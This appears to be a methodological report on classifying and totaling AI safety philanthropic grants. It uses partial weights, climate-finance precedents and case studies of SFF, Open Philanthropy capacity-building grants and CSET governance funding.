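A partial weight allows a counter to include some of a grant without including all of it. If a₁ is the amount of the first grant and w₁ is its weight, between 0 and 1, then:

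Weighted total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Grants that clearly pass the inclusion rule get a weight of 1 and those that clearly fail get 0, but choosing weights for the rest is difficult.

The simplest method is to count all of a grant if the person counting judges AI to be its main purpose, and none of it otherwise. This is quick and avoids made-up fractions, but it makes the total very sensitive to a few large grants. FHI's 2018 award, for example, adds either $12.25 million or nothing. The errors also may not cancel out. If ten centers each received $1 million and spent 30% of it on AI safety, the count would miss all $3 million. If they each spent 60%, it would include $10 million instead of $6 million.

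Using a share based on the grantee's projects or budget would fix this, if the data existed. Farquhar used such shares for organizations that focus partly on AI safety. If FHI's accounts had shown 40% of its spending going to AI, the 2018 award would have added $4.9 million. Foreign aid offers a precedent, since governments give international agencies money that isn't tied to any project. ONE Campaign's *The Climate Finance Files Methodology* (2023) multiplies each such contribution by the share of the agency's spending that goes to climate, averaged over two years.

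Few centers publish a budget by subject, so anyone counting grants may have to use staff numbers or publications instead. Publications are a poor substitute, because a short paper counts as much as a long, expensive project. Even a perfect budget would only show how a center spends its money on average, and a new grant may pay for something else. FHI's 2017 grant, for example, went to reserves and junior staff, while academic grants covered most of its existing budget. The share of a center's budget spent on AI safety is therefore a reasonable default for counting general support, but it should be dropped whenever the record explains what the new money was for.

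A fixed partial weight counts the same fraction of every mixed grant as AI safety funding. With a weight of one half, the 2018 award adds $6.1 million to the total. This method takes almost no work and treats all grantees alike, but its accuracy depends on the fraction, which is usually a guess.

McAleese used this kind of weight for a whole fund in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The Long-Term Future Fund granted $6.67 million in 2023, and McAleese assumed that about two-thirds of its grants were related to AI safety, giving $4.3 million. The assumption seems reasonable for 2023 but would be wrong for the fund's whole history. McAleese estimates that the fund had spent roughly $20 million since 2017, of which about $10 million was related to AI safety. Applying two-thirds to the total would give $13.3 million, a third too much. The fund published most of its individual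 grants, so someone with enough time could classify them instead of relying on the assumption.

The last option is to give a lower bound that excludes every mixed grant and an upper bound that counts them all in full. The 2018 award then adds between nothing and $12.25 million. This is the most honest treatment when there is no information about how a grant was split, though the range can be too wide to be useful. Evidence about how the money was spent can narrow the range. AI safety's share of FHI's award was certainly above zero, because some of the money went to AI governance, and below one, because some went to biosecurity.

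A workable ruling for the codebook is to use these methods in order of how much they depend on evidence:

- If the funder or grantee has published a division of the grant by subject, use it.
- If not, and the grant is general support, use the grantee's spending by subject in the award year and the year before.
- If neither exists, report a lower and an upper bound, and use the midpoint only where a table needs a single number.

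Most of these centers get the same weight under the narrow and broad rules because their AI work mainly concerns catastrophic risks. Small grants like GCRI's $140,000 aren't worth hours of analysis, since they could barely change a field-wide total. If the codebook also covers other causes, the weights for one grant must add up to no more than 1, or the same dollars will be counted under both AI and biosecurity.

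### Coding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants from Jaan Tallinn. Every row gives the purpose as "general support", either of an organization or of a named project. These entries give little indication of which grants are for AI safety, so anyone counting them has to look at the grantees.

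In September 2025, Juan García estimated a lower and an upper bound for each cause's share of Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) money, in a post that Longterm Wiki's *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* partly reproduces. García looked briefly at the websites of the 89 recommended organizations and assigned each to one or two causes. The lower bound for a cause includes only organizations that García was highly confident worked mainly or entirely on it. The upper bound adds the full amount for every organization that had the cause as one of two, as if the fund had meant all of it for that cause.

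| Cause | Lower bound | Upper bound | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28,167,000 | $30,623,950 | $29,395,475 |
| Biosecurity | $2,254,000 | $2,879,000 | $2,566,500 |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $30,000 | $292,000 | $161,000 |
| Various other causes | $1,324,000 | $2,893,950 | $2,108,975 |

The midpoints add up to $34,231,950, of which AI is 86%. At the bounds, AI's share would be 82% or 89%.

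The lower bounds add up to $31,775,000, so $2,456,950 went to organizations with two causes. The gap between the two bounds for AI is the same amount, so AI was one of the two causes for every one of these organizations. García's midpoint is therefore equivalent to counting half of each of their grants as AI funding.

Nothing in the data supports counting half of the mixed organizations' money as AI spending rather than some other share. If AI was 20% of what they did with the money, the total would be $28.7 million, and if it was 80%, the total would be $30.1 million. The midpoint would be a best estimate if errors in either direction were equally likely, but García gives no evidence for that. Most of the fund's money goes to AI, so it may have chosen many of these organizations for their AI work, which would probably put the true figure nearer the upper bound. But organizations can spend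 general support on whatever they like, so the figure could also be nearer the lower bound. Since the midpoint is a convention, a table that uses it should also give the bounds.

The choice has little effect in this round because mixed organizations received 7% of the money. If García's other codes are right, the midpoint can't be wrong by more than $1.2 million, or about 4%. There is more uncertainty about whether the money was paid. SFF made $9.7 million of its recommendations, or 28% of the round, as matching pledges, which it pays only if the grantee raises money from other donors.

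García's bounds also don't account for organizations wrongly coded as having a single cause. The lower bound for biosecurity equals the combined awards to SecureBio ($754,000) and SecureDNA ($1,500,000), so García evidently coded both as biosecurity only. But SecureBio also works on AI benchmarks, as its $37,000 grant from Open Philanthropy shows. Coding it as mixed would raise the upper bound for AI to $31.4 million. García says the categories may contain errors, but would be extremely surprised if corrections changed any cause's share by more than a few percent. This correction is consistent with that, since SecureBio's award is about 2% of the round.

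García's total is $103,000 less than the sum of the awards on the published list, another small discrepancy. The award to Forethought Research was exactly $103,000, so a missing row probably explains the difference. Longterm Wiki makes a much larger error in its summary of the post, reporting that about $34 million went to AI. That is the total for the whole round, and it is about 16% more than García's midpoint for AI.

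García considered only what the organizations had done in the last two years, partly to save time but mostly because many earlier grantees had recently moved mainly or entirely into AI. General support pays for an organization's future work, and its recent work is a better guide to that than its founding mission or its whole record. A review of everything these organizations had ever done would probably have underestimated AI's share.

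The same restriction means the codes go out of date. Suppose an organization worked on nuclear war in 2019 and on AI in 2025. Using its 2025 code for both years would add its 2019 grant to the AI safety total, which would overstate early funding and make growth look slower than it was. García believes that earlier rounds gave more to nuclear risk, general disaster resilience and other causes, but didn't analyze those rounds in the same depth. Anyone building a multi-year series should record the year each grantee's weight applies to and recheck the weight for each round.

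### What partial weights did to climate-aid totals

Governments have been dealing with mixed grants in climate aid for more than two decades, with far more money involved. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, collects statistics on foreign aid. Donors tag each project with the Rio markers, named after the 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro that produced the UN's environmental conventions. The OECD's *Increasing transparency between climate and development finance* (2024) defines three scores:

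- Principal: the objective is fundamental to the project's design. A donor can test this by asking whether it would have funded the project without that objective.
- Significant: the objective is important, but not one of the main reasons for the project.
- Not targeted: the donor checked the project and found that it did not pursue the objective.

These scores would suit AI safety grants fairly well. AI looks like a principal objective of FHI's 2017 grant, because much of the funder's case for it concerned AI. An organization that forecasts world events and asks some questions about AI might score "significant". However, the test depends on the funder's motives, which outsiders often can't see.

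Each score applies to a whole project and doesn't divide its funding. ONE Campaign points out that the system's designers meant it to identify relevant projects, not to track sums. But donors needed sums for their reports under the UN climate convention, so most attached a percentage to each score.

Donors chose very different percentages. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied to Climate Change Rio marker data* (2024) covers 30 donors, 20 of which mainly use fixed percentages. Nearly all of these 20 count a project in full if climate is its principal objective, except Switzerland, which counts 85%. If climate is a significant objective but not the principal one, Canada counts 30%, Norway 40%, Germany and Japan 50%, and Poland and Czechia 100%. Such a project worth $10 million would add $3 million to Canada's climate finance and $10 million to Poland's.

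Donors that examine projects one by one tend to find lower shares. According to the OECD, the most common values for significant projects are 10–30% in Belgium, 10% or 20% in Finland, and 22% or 23% at France's development agency. The Netherlands normally uses 40%, but found shares of 1% to 27% in a selection of larger programs it examined. Those programs weren't a random sample, and the donors fund different things, so these figures don't prove that 40% is too high in general. But they are a good reason to suspect that round numbers like 40% or 50% are generous.

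An individual project's actual share can be much further from any fixed weight. In an OECD example, the World Bank counted $4.9 million, or 8%, of a $61.2 million entry for a transport project in India as climate finance. Applying a 40% weight would have given $24.5 million, five times as much. An AI safety total includes far fewer grants than climate aid has projects, so one such error in a large grant would affect the total more.

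The choice of weights has a big effect on overall totals too. In *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a method note for the charity Oxfam, Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026) estimated rich countries' climate support with a low and a high set of weights. The low set counted 85% of principal projects and 30% of significant ones. The high set counted up to 100% of principal projects and up to 50% of most of the significant ones, but never more than the donor claimed. The high estimate for 2024 was $44.5 billion, 37% above the low estimate of $32.5 billion.

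Both figures are far below the $136.7 billion that the OECD reported for that year. Kowalzig and colleagues attribute most of that gap to loans rather than weights, because the official total includes loans at face value even though borrowers have to repay them.

Weights also affect how fast funding appears to grow. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* counted principal projects in full and significant ones at 40%, and found that climate finance from governments' direct aid rose from $4.5 billion in 2009 to $22.4 billion in 2022. The vast majority of the increase in climate-tagged aid came from significant projects, which earlier studies had found donors misclassify most often. Weighting these projects more heavily would therefore have shown faster growth in dollars, even though donors funded the same projects.

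Some of the growth in recorded climate aid came from better record-keeping. In 2009, donors had not checked $37.4 billion of aid for climate objectives, and by 2021 that had fallen to $4.0 billion. Assuming that the unchecked projects had the same mix of scores as the rest, Development Initiatives estimated that climate aid rose from $8.9 billion to $24.1 billion, less than threefold instead of fivefold. AI safety totals could have the same problem, because older grant descriptions may not mention AI work that a funder would now put in the title.

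A 40% weight is popular mainly because other people use it. ONE Campaign calls its choice of 40% "quite arbitrary" but defends it as better than counting everything, fairly common among donors, and usable where no project-level data exist. Those are fair reasons to use one weight for all donors, which at least makes them comparable. They aren't evidence that 40% of the money went to climate, and there is even less reason to think the number would apply to AI safety.

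Letting each funder choose its own weight would be worse, because two funders could give identical grants to CSER and get credit for different amounts. That would also distort the largest funder's share. Even a single donor may use different weights for different subjects. The OECD's 2022 survey found that Canada, Germany and Switzerland counted significant projects in full when reporting on desertification, but not when reporting on climate. A project with both objectives could therefore add more than its full value across the two reports.

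It is safest to store the score and the weight in separate columns. The score records a judgment about the grant, while the weight only converts that judgment into dollars, so a reader who prefers a weight of 30% over 50% can recalculate total AI safety funding without recoding any grants. The unweighted sum of the mixed grants should appear next to the total to show how much the total depends on the weight.

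This doesn't protect against changes in how funders describe their work. As AI gets more attention, organizations that study pandemics or forecasting will probably mention it more often, and only some of that will reflect real changes in their work. One check is to recode a sample of old grants by the current standard. Development Initiatives did something similar for the British foreign ministry by training a model on how the ministry classified projects in 2022 and applying it to earlier years. The official figures showed a 34% increase in the ministry's climate finance since 2016, but under a constant standard the increase was 7%.

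## Effective altruism community building and AI safety training

Grants that recruit and train people are often harder to classify than grants to research centers, because funders group so many of them under a single label. Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building program paid for alignment courses, a web forum, advertising for career advice and the main effective altruism charity. Counting the whole program as AI safety funding includes money that also supports work on pandemics, global poverty and animal welfare, but excluding it all omits much of the field's training.

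### Four kinds of grant, one label

The eight grants below come from that program, two for each kind of work.

| Kind | Grant | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for AI safety work | ARENA, January 2025 | $1,037,061 | Skills for technical work on AI alignment |
| Training for AI safety work | BlueDot Impact, June 2025 | $25,649,888 | General support over three years |
| Shared infrastructure | Lightcone Infrastructure, 2023 | $2,960,000 | General support, mostly for the LessWrong forum and new projects |
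| Shared infrastructure | London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), 2025 | $1,647,005 | General support |
| Career advice | 80,000 Hours, October 2024 | $6,600,000 | General support |
| Career advice | 80,000 Hours, February 2025 | $2,700,000 | Marketing and advertising |
| General effective altruism | Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), May 2024 | $23,153,562 | General support |
| General effective altruism | CEA, 2024 | $322,536 | Support for its groups team |

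Seven of the eight grants have the capacity-building label. The exception is the Lightcone grant. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) lists it under the focus area of growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, which is an earlier description of the same program. A search by label therefore can't separate a grant for an alignment course from a grant for an effective altruism group.

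The two infrastructure grants differ a lot in purpose, though they look similar. LISA is a research center that houses AI safety projects, and all the aims listed in Longterm Wiki's *London Initiative for Safe AI* concern AI. Lightcone runs LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Lighthaven, an event campus in Berkeley. AI safety researchers use all three heavily, but so do other people. In 2025, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, it built websites for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about advanced AI, and for a report on reforming the Democratic Party. It also ran a conference for bloggers.

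80,000 Hours is also hard to classify. Its advice now favors careers in AI, but Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours* (2025) describes the $2.7 million only as funding to advertise advice on "the world's most pressing problems". CEA has an even broader purpose. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* describes it as a charity that builds and supports the effective altruism community, whatever cause its members choose.

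The grantee's name isn't enough to determine whether a grant counts as AI safety funding. Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Effective Altruism $250,000 for an AI safety office at Harvard, which it filed under AI risk, and $5.3 million for a biosecurity coworking space.

### The ARENA grant and its label

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London that covers interpretability, reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models. The label on its 2025 grant is far from the grant's purpose. The funder's page, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025), lists the amount as £817,200, or about $1,000,000. A later version, Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025), lists an updated figure of $1,037,061.

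In both versions, the grant's purpose is to teach machine learning engineering so that people can contribute directly to AI alignment in technical roles. The grant's title describes the course as an "AI Safety Technical Program". But both versions list the grant under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

The funder's label seems to identify the team that handled the ARENA grant, which recruits and trains people to work on several risks, so the label is probably not a mistake. But it doesn't determine whether the grant counts as AI safety funding. By the purpose test, the grant counts in full under both the narrow and the broad rule.

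Copies of the records can add to the confusion. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2026) tags ARENA's $98,186 grant from November 2023 "Navigating Transformative AI", while Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* gives the $318,272 grant from July 2024 the capacity-building tag. The copies may date from before and after the funder renamed its programs. Someone filtering these three grants for the AI tag or the old AI label would find $98,186 of the $1.45 million total.

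A grant to MATS, a mentoring program for aspiring researchers, could be counted twice. Good Ventures' *MATS Research* (2024) lists $660,000 under AI risk for the winter 2024–25 cohort's research expenses. A later Open Philanthropy entry lists two grants under capacity building, totaling $2,321,550, for research by the same cohort. The $660,000 is probably one of those two grants, so anyone totaling AI safety funding should check before adding it to the $2,321,550.

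BlueDot's purpose seems to change between records. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact* (2024) describes online courses that help people increase the impact of their careers, and doesn't mention AI. A year later, Good Ventures described BlueDot's mission as building the workforce needed to navigate transformative AI safely. Manifund says BlueDot started in 2022 as an AI safety training organization, so the 2024 description is more likely vague than a sign that BlueDot was doing something else. The 2024 grant amount also changed, from about $4.98 million to the $2,468,511 listed in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact*.

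### What the GCR Opportunities Fund contains

Since the reorganization in November 2025, much of the uncertainty about which grants count as AI safety funding has concerned Coefficient Giving's GCR Opportunities Fund. Coefficient Giving says the fund's work includes support for the effective altruism movement, academic research, fellowships and people moving into careers on global catastrophic risks, with a primary focus on AI and biotechnology.

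Manifund found 43 grants worth $85.0 million listed for 2025, averaging about $2 million each. For 2026, the fund had listed 13 grants worth $46.3 million by mid-October. The share of the total that concerns AI therefore depends on a few large awards.

The next table shows eight 2025 grants of more than $1 million. Six had the capacity-building label. The other two, to FAR.AI and PIBBSS, come from Good Ventures, which tags them "Global Catastrophic Risks".

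| Grant | Amount | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, general support | $25,649,888 | Mostly |
| FAR.AI, AI field-building | $6,650,000 | Yes |
| 80,000 Hours, marketing | $2,700,000 | Partly |
| ERA, AI fellowships | $2,344,072 | Yes |
| MATS, research expenses | $2,321,550 | Yes |
| PIBBSS, AI safety fellowship | $1,686,290 | Yes |
| LISA, general support | $1,647,005 | Yes |
| ARENA, technical training | $1,037,061 | Yes |

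These grants total $44.0 million. If BlueDot counts in full and 80,000 Hours doesn't count at all, 94% of the money is specific to AI. BlueDot accounts for more than half of the sample, and without it the figure is 85%. Smaller awards on the Good Ventures list are more varied. They include $954,911 for AI safety bootcamps, but also two grants whose titles don't mention AI, $916,374 to Non-Trivial and $244,728 for fellowships at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory.

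Applying 94% to the $85.0 million would be wrong, though, because the sample comes from the old program and from a tag that can cover AI grants outside it. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* tags a $4.1 million grant "Global Catastrophic Risks", but the grant's description places it under AI risk. When Coefficient Giving divided the old program's work, the grants most obviously about AI were the most likely to go to the AI fund. If all eight grants stayed in the Opportunities Fund, their AI-specific part would be 49% of the $85.0 million, and nearly half of the fund would remain unsampled. If only BlueDot's grant stayed, it would be 30% of the $85.0 million.

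The older grants suggest that much of the fund isn't specific to AI. CEA received 18 grants totaling $99.4 million under the capacity-building label, and Open Philanthropy lists 13 grants to 80,000 Hours totaling $39.4 million. If the funder moved all of these to the Opportunities Fund, which seems likely for CEA at least, they would make up about a third of its lifetime total of more than $400 million. An award the size of CEA's May 2024 grant would have been 27% of the 2025 total.

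A reasonable guess is that between one-third and two-thirds of the $85.0 million, or roughly $28 million to $57 million, was specific to AI. This guess is only a stopgap, because classifying each of the 43 grants would take less time than defending an estimate for the whole fund.

### Where participants end up

The simplest reason to count capacity-building grants as AI safety funding is the funder's stated aim. Open Philanthropy wrote that the program aimed to get more people trying to prevent catastrophes, with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI. Eli Rose, who now directs the GCR Opportunities Fund, wrote more specifically in a comment reproduced by Lightcone Infrastructure that a large part of the team's funding aimed to direct more people and knowledge toward AI safety.

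That supports counting a large part of the money, but not all. The funder's aim is also weaker evidence for a general grant than for an AI course, because a community funded in the hope of producing AI researchers may spend most of its time on other things.

Placement data are a better test, and they support the case for MATS quite strongly. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, out of 446 participants over four years. If the figure is roughly right, the program mostly achieves the purpose of its grants. Fellows have also co-authored more than 150 papers, so some of the money pays for research during the program, not only for the chance of research later.

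The breakdown by employer is much less reliable. According to an analysis of a 2025 alumni survey by MATS, respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. In its table, 94% of the 18 respondents from one cohort worked at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs (the companies developing the most advanced AI), so nearly all of them would have to be in both categories. The text below the table gives the share at AI safety organizations as "50–80%+", but the table's range is 83% to 100%. These figures are too unreliable to use as partial weights.

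ARENA's reports mostly measure participants' career intentions. At the end of the early 2026 course, ARENA found that four of the 29 participants were in recruitment processes for technical AI safety jobs, and another 24 were applying or planning to apply. At the end of the previous course, four participants had confirmed offers and 23 were applying or planning to apply. Eight participants in an earlier course had confirmed offers, but ARENA noted that most had them before they arrived.

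ARENA's reports show that it recruited people who wanted to work in AI safety, but not how many people it moved into the field. One of its main selection criteria is how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety instead of general AI development, partly because the course teaches skills useful for both. This criterion is good evidence about the grant's purpose, which the inclusion rule is based on.

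BlueDot recruited people at an earlier stage. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* estimates that only 18 of the 342 people offered places, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. Because so few were already in the field, later moves into it are more informative than they would be for a program full of existing researchers. Those moves still don't isolate the effect of the course, because people who apply to study alignment are already more likely than most to look for work in it.

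Even low placement wouldn't be a good reason to discount a training grant. Funding tallies include research grants that produce no useful findings, so they should also include all of a MATS grant, even though 20% of alumni work elsewhere. Removing 20% of the $2.32 million in research expenses would exclude about $460,000 that the funder gave for AI safety. Placement data are more useful for checking a grant's stated purpose. If almost nobody from an "AI safety" course tried to work on AI safety, that description would be less credible.

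The closest thing to placement data for career advice and effective altruism groups is a survey that asked people what had influenced them, rather than following participants into jobs. The funder's capacity-building team surveyed about 350 people in 2023, most of them chosen because the team thought they were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks. Respondents could each choose up to four influences that had mattered most to them. According to figures reproduced by Lightcone Infrastructure, about 125 chose 80,000 Hours, 90 chose university groups and 70 chose effective altruism conferences. About 40 chose LessWrong, not counting the writing of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

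The survey is evidence that general effective altruism work brought people into the field, but it doesn't measure what share of that work concerned AI. It started with people who already worked on catastrophic risks and asked what had influenced them, so the result of 125 would be the same whether 80,000 Hours had advised 500 people or 500,000. Assigning a weight to 80,000 Hours would require starting with the people it advised and seeing what they went on to do.

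Rose also acknowledged that the survey favored people who had benefited, and doubted that it captured negative effects well. The respondents worked on biosecurity and other risks as well as AI, so even the 125 can't all count as AI safety placements.

The other main objection is that counting inputs makes the field look larger than it is. If a foundation spends $1 million on training and $1 million on research, the $2 million total accurately measures its giving but overstates the research being done. The overstatement may be large when jobs are scarce. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that highly selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out of AI safety. If so, more training money might produce more applicants without many more researchers.

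That is a good reason to show training on its own line, but not to leave it out, because the inclusion rule already covers field-building and isn't meant to measure research output. The exception is regranted money, which should count only once. In September 2026 BlueDot took over Coefficient Giving's program for people changing careers, along with a grant to support it, so a total that includes that grant has to leave out the awards BlueDot makes with it.

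### Rulings for the codebook

The four kinds need separate rulings, none of which depends on the label:

- Training: count the full amount under both rules if the course or fellowship mainly prepares people for AI safety work.
- Shared infrastructure: count the full amount if the grantee mainly serves AI safety work. Otherwise use lower and upper bounds, as for other mixed grants.
- Career advice: use lower and upper bounds based on what the organization was promoting in the year of the grant.
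- General effective altruism groups and events: leave them out of the main total and list the amount separately.

Whether training grants count affects the 2025 total more than any other classification decision. Counting the five training and fellowship grants in the sample, to BlueDot, ERA, MATS, PIBBSS and ARENA, adds $33.0 million. BlueDot's grant accounts for $25.6 million of that. BlueDot also funds biosecurity projects, so counting its whole grant probably overstates the total a little. If a fifth of the money went to biosecurity, the total would be $5.1 million too high. A published budget by subject would justify counting less of the grant.

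Among infrastructure grants, LISA's general support and FAR.AI's field-building grant count in full, adding $8.3 million. Lightcone's 2023 grant adds between nothing and $2.96 million, with a midpoint of $1.48 million. The grant record divides this into $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work, but neither part is limited to AI. An earlier award to Lightcone would add between nothing and its full $4.5 million to the 2022 total. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure* describes the purpose of that award as improving human rationality and the long-term future.

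It may be reasonable to give more recent donations to Lightcone a higher weight. Lightcone presents much of its 2025 work as helping people understand transformative AI, and it spent about $3.1 million more than it earned that year. Counting half of that as AI safety funding would add $1.55 million. Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Lightcone by then, so the weight mostly affects the totals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and individual donors.

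The marketing grant to 80,000 Hours adds between $0 and $2.7 million to the 2025 total, with a midpoint of $1.35 million. The October 2024 grant adds between $0 and $6.6 million to the 2024 total, with a midpoint of $3.3 million. Because the organization's advice has changed over time, giving all 13 listed grants a weight of one half would probably overstate early AI safety funding. It would add $19.7 million, including $15.0 million for grants made before October 2024.

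The total excludes general effective altruism support, which leaves out $23.5 million of CEA's 2024 grants. Including that money would raise McAleese's figure of $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy that year by 37%. This exclusion is the most debatable of the four rulings, because the 2023 survey suggests that groups and conferences did bring people into AI safety. But the grants paid to build a community with several causes, and the records don't include a usable estimate of AI's share. Farquhar mostly left out rationality training for a similar reason.

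The ruling shouldn't exclude groups just because they resemble effective altruism groups. Open Philanthropy gave the Cambridge AI Safety Hub $209,765 for operating costs and AI Safety Argentina $77,000 for research scholarships. Both grants had the capacity-building label and count in full. The $602,000 for EA Funds' operating expenses had the same label but doesn't count, because EA Funds also makes grants for animal welfare and global health.

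## AI governance and policy

A policy think tank that works almost entirely on AI can still be hard to classify, because many of the questions governments ask about AI have little to do with safety. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defines AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, politics and institutions that influence AI's effects on society. That definition includes both rules for AI in nuclear command and retraining programs for call-center workers.

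Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank founded in 2019, works across much of that range. In its annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) describes seven research teams. One examined nearly 3,000 Chinese defense contract awards related to AI, and another studied how AI is changing labor markets. Others worked on cybersecurity, biotechnology, semiconductor supply chains and new AI legislation. That year CSET also held a workshop on the automation of AI research, a subject closely tied to loss of human control, and advised the Pentagon on adopting AI.

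Sorting this work by its effects is no easier. Export controls on advanced chips, for example, might slow a dangerous race or make it more hostile. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, wrote that it didn't know whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks, or increase them by favoring countries with lower safety standards. It was just as unsure about speeding up AI development. Counting only the policy work that lowers catastrophic risk would require answering questions that Open Philanthropy couldn't, so grants have to be coded by their purpose.

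### The CSET grants over time

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019 to launch the center. Open Philanthropy thought national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which doesn't prevent accidents and could worsen an arms race. It hoped the center would give them better advice. It said the grant was unusually large partly because a new center needs a long commitment.

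Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and Open Philanthropy another $38.92 million over three years that August. It filed all three grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Together they come to $101.9 million, or about 23% of the $450 million that Open Philanthropy gave as the program's lifetime total in May 2025. (The page says "$450+ million", so the true share is probably a little lower, but it stays above a fifth unless the program had given more than $509 million.)

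Press coverage of the August 2021 award gives a different amount from the $38.92 million that Open Philanthropy recorded. CSET announced an increase of $42 million, which is close to the sum of that award and a separate $3.33 million Open Philanthropy gave CSET to study risky research in the biosciences. Open Philanthropy filed the smaller grant under biosecurity, so an AI safety total that used the $42 million figure would include about $3 million of biosecurity money.

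Whether the first grant counts as AI safety funding greatly affects the 2019 total. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* put the funder's AI giving up to that point at over $110 million, and this grant made up about half of it. The grant was nearly 24 times the $2.325 million that Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists for that year's class of fellows.

The grant is even larger than the 80,000 Hours estimate of about $40 million for all effective altruism spending on AI risk that year. That estimate must have spread the CSET grant, discounted it or left it out. Suppose it included one-fifth of the grant, or $11 million. Other spending would then have been $29 million, and the total would depend on CSET as follows:

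| Treatment of the $55 million | Added to 2019 | Total for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted at once | $55.0 million | $84.0 million |
| Counted at once, with a weight of one half | $27.5 million | $56.5 million |
| Spread over five years | $11.0 million | $40.0 million |
| Spread, with a weight of one half | $5.5 million | $34.5 million |
| Excluded | $0 | $29.0 million |

If the $40 million excludes CSET entirely, each total would be $11 million higher. Either way, counting the whole grant in one year more than doubles the total compared with excluding it. It also makes the next year's drop misleading. If other spending had stayed at $29 million in 2020, the total would have fallen by 65%, even though CSET was still using the grant.

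Spreading each grant over its term fixes that, but the terms in the funder's records may not match how long the money lasted. The five-year and three-year terms both end by 2024, but CSET described the combined funding as covering 2019 to 2025. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, reported that the center could sustain itself for that whole period. The next table shows the three AI grants in millions of dollars. The second row counts the $8 million in 2021 because its record has no term, and the third spreads both 2021 grants evenly through 2025.

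| Method | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award year | 55.0 | 0 | 46.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded terms | 11.0 | 11.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Through 2025 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

The grantee's account is the better guide for spreading the money across years, because a count based on the funder's terms would show nothing for CSET in 2024 and 2025. If the main total counts grants in the year they were awarded, it should include a note about CSET for both 2019 and 2021.

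These two awards can also dominate a trend. In 2022, *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* took the 107 grants under the AI label and fitted a straight line to the annual totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rose by $9.3 million a year in 2020 dollars. In a least-squares fit to seven consecutive years, each total affects the slope in proportion to its distance from the middle year, here 2018, and the squares of those distances add up to 28. CSET's contribution to the slope is therefore:

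(1 × $55 million + 3 × $46.92 million) ÷ 28 ≈ $7.0 million a year

The trend is not adjusted for inflation, which would change it only slightly. Without CSET, it would have risen by $2 million to $3 million a year. Spreading the grants over their recorded terms would have given a rise of about $7 million a year. The analysis used the trend to predict $105 million of AI grants in 2025, so most of the growth it projected came from CSET.

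### How other funders file similar work

Open Philanthropy's AI label at least makes its CSET grants easy to find. Other foundations have funded CSET or similar work under labels that wouldn't come up in a search for AI safety.

| Funder and recipient | Amount | What the grant supports | Funder's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to CSET, January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch of the center | Potential Risks from Advanced AI |
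| Hewlett to CSET, December 2023 | $300,000 | The center | Cyber |
| Packard to the SAFE AI Forum Institute, 2025 | $300,000 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Special Initiatives |
| Packard to the SAFE AI Forum Institute, 2026 | $150,000 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance |

The "Cyber" label comes from the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, and it made some sense given Hewlett's history with CSET. Hewlett gave $2 million in November 2019 to start the center's CyberAI program, which studies AI in cyberattacks and cyberdefense, and renewed its support with $3 million in March 2022. But Hewlett's $275,000 grant of October 2024 went to the center as a whole, and its description covers the future of work, military uses of AI, biotechnology and competition between countries. The four grants total $5.6 million.

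Packard's grants are a clearer example, because the label changed while the project stayed the same. According to the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, the dialogues bring together leading scientists from around the world to work on mitigating risks from AI. That purpose sounds very much like AI safety, but the 2026 grant is in a program on democracy and rights, so someone who excluded that program as unrelated would miss it.

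CSET's remaining donors fund other purposes. Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $250,000 for research on how the US government could use generative AI to improve citizens' well-being, and the risks of doing so. CSET reported $500,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for its CyberAI work, to develop diverse talent and protect democratic ideals. Foundations concerned mainly with rights and fairness also fund security policy. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* includes $2 million for the AI Now Institute's work on national security and AI.

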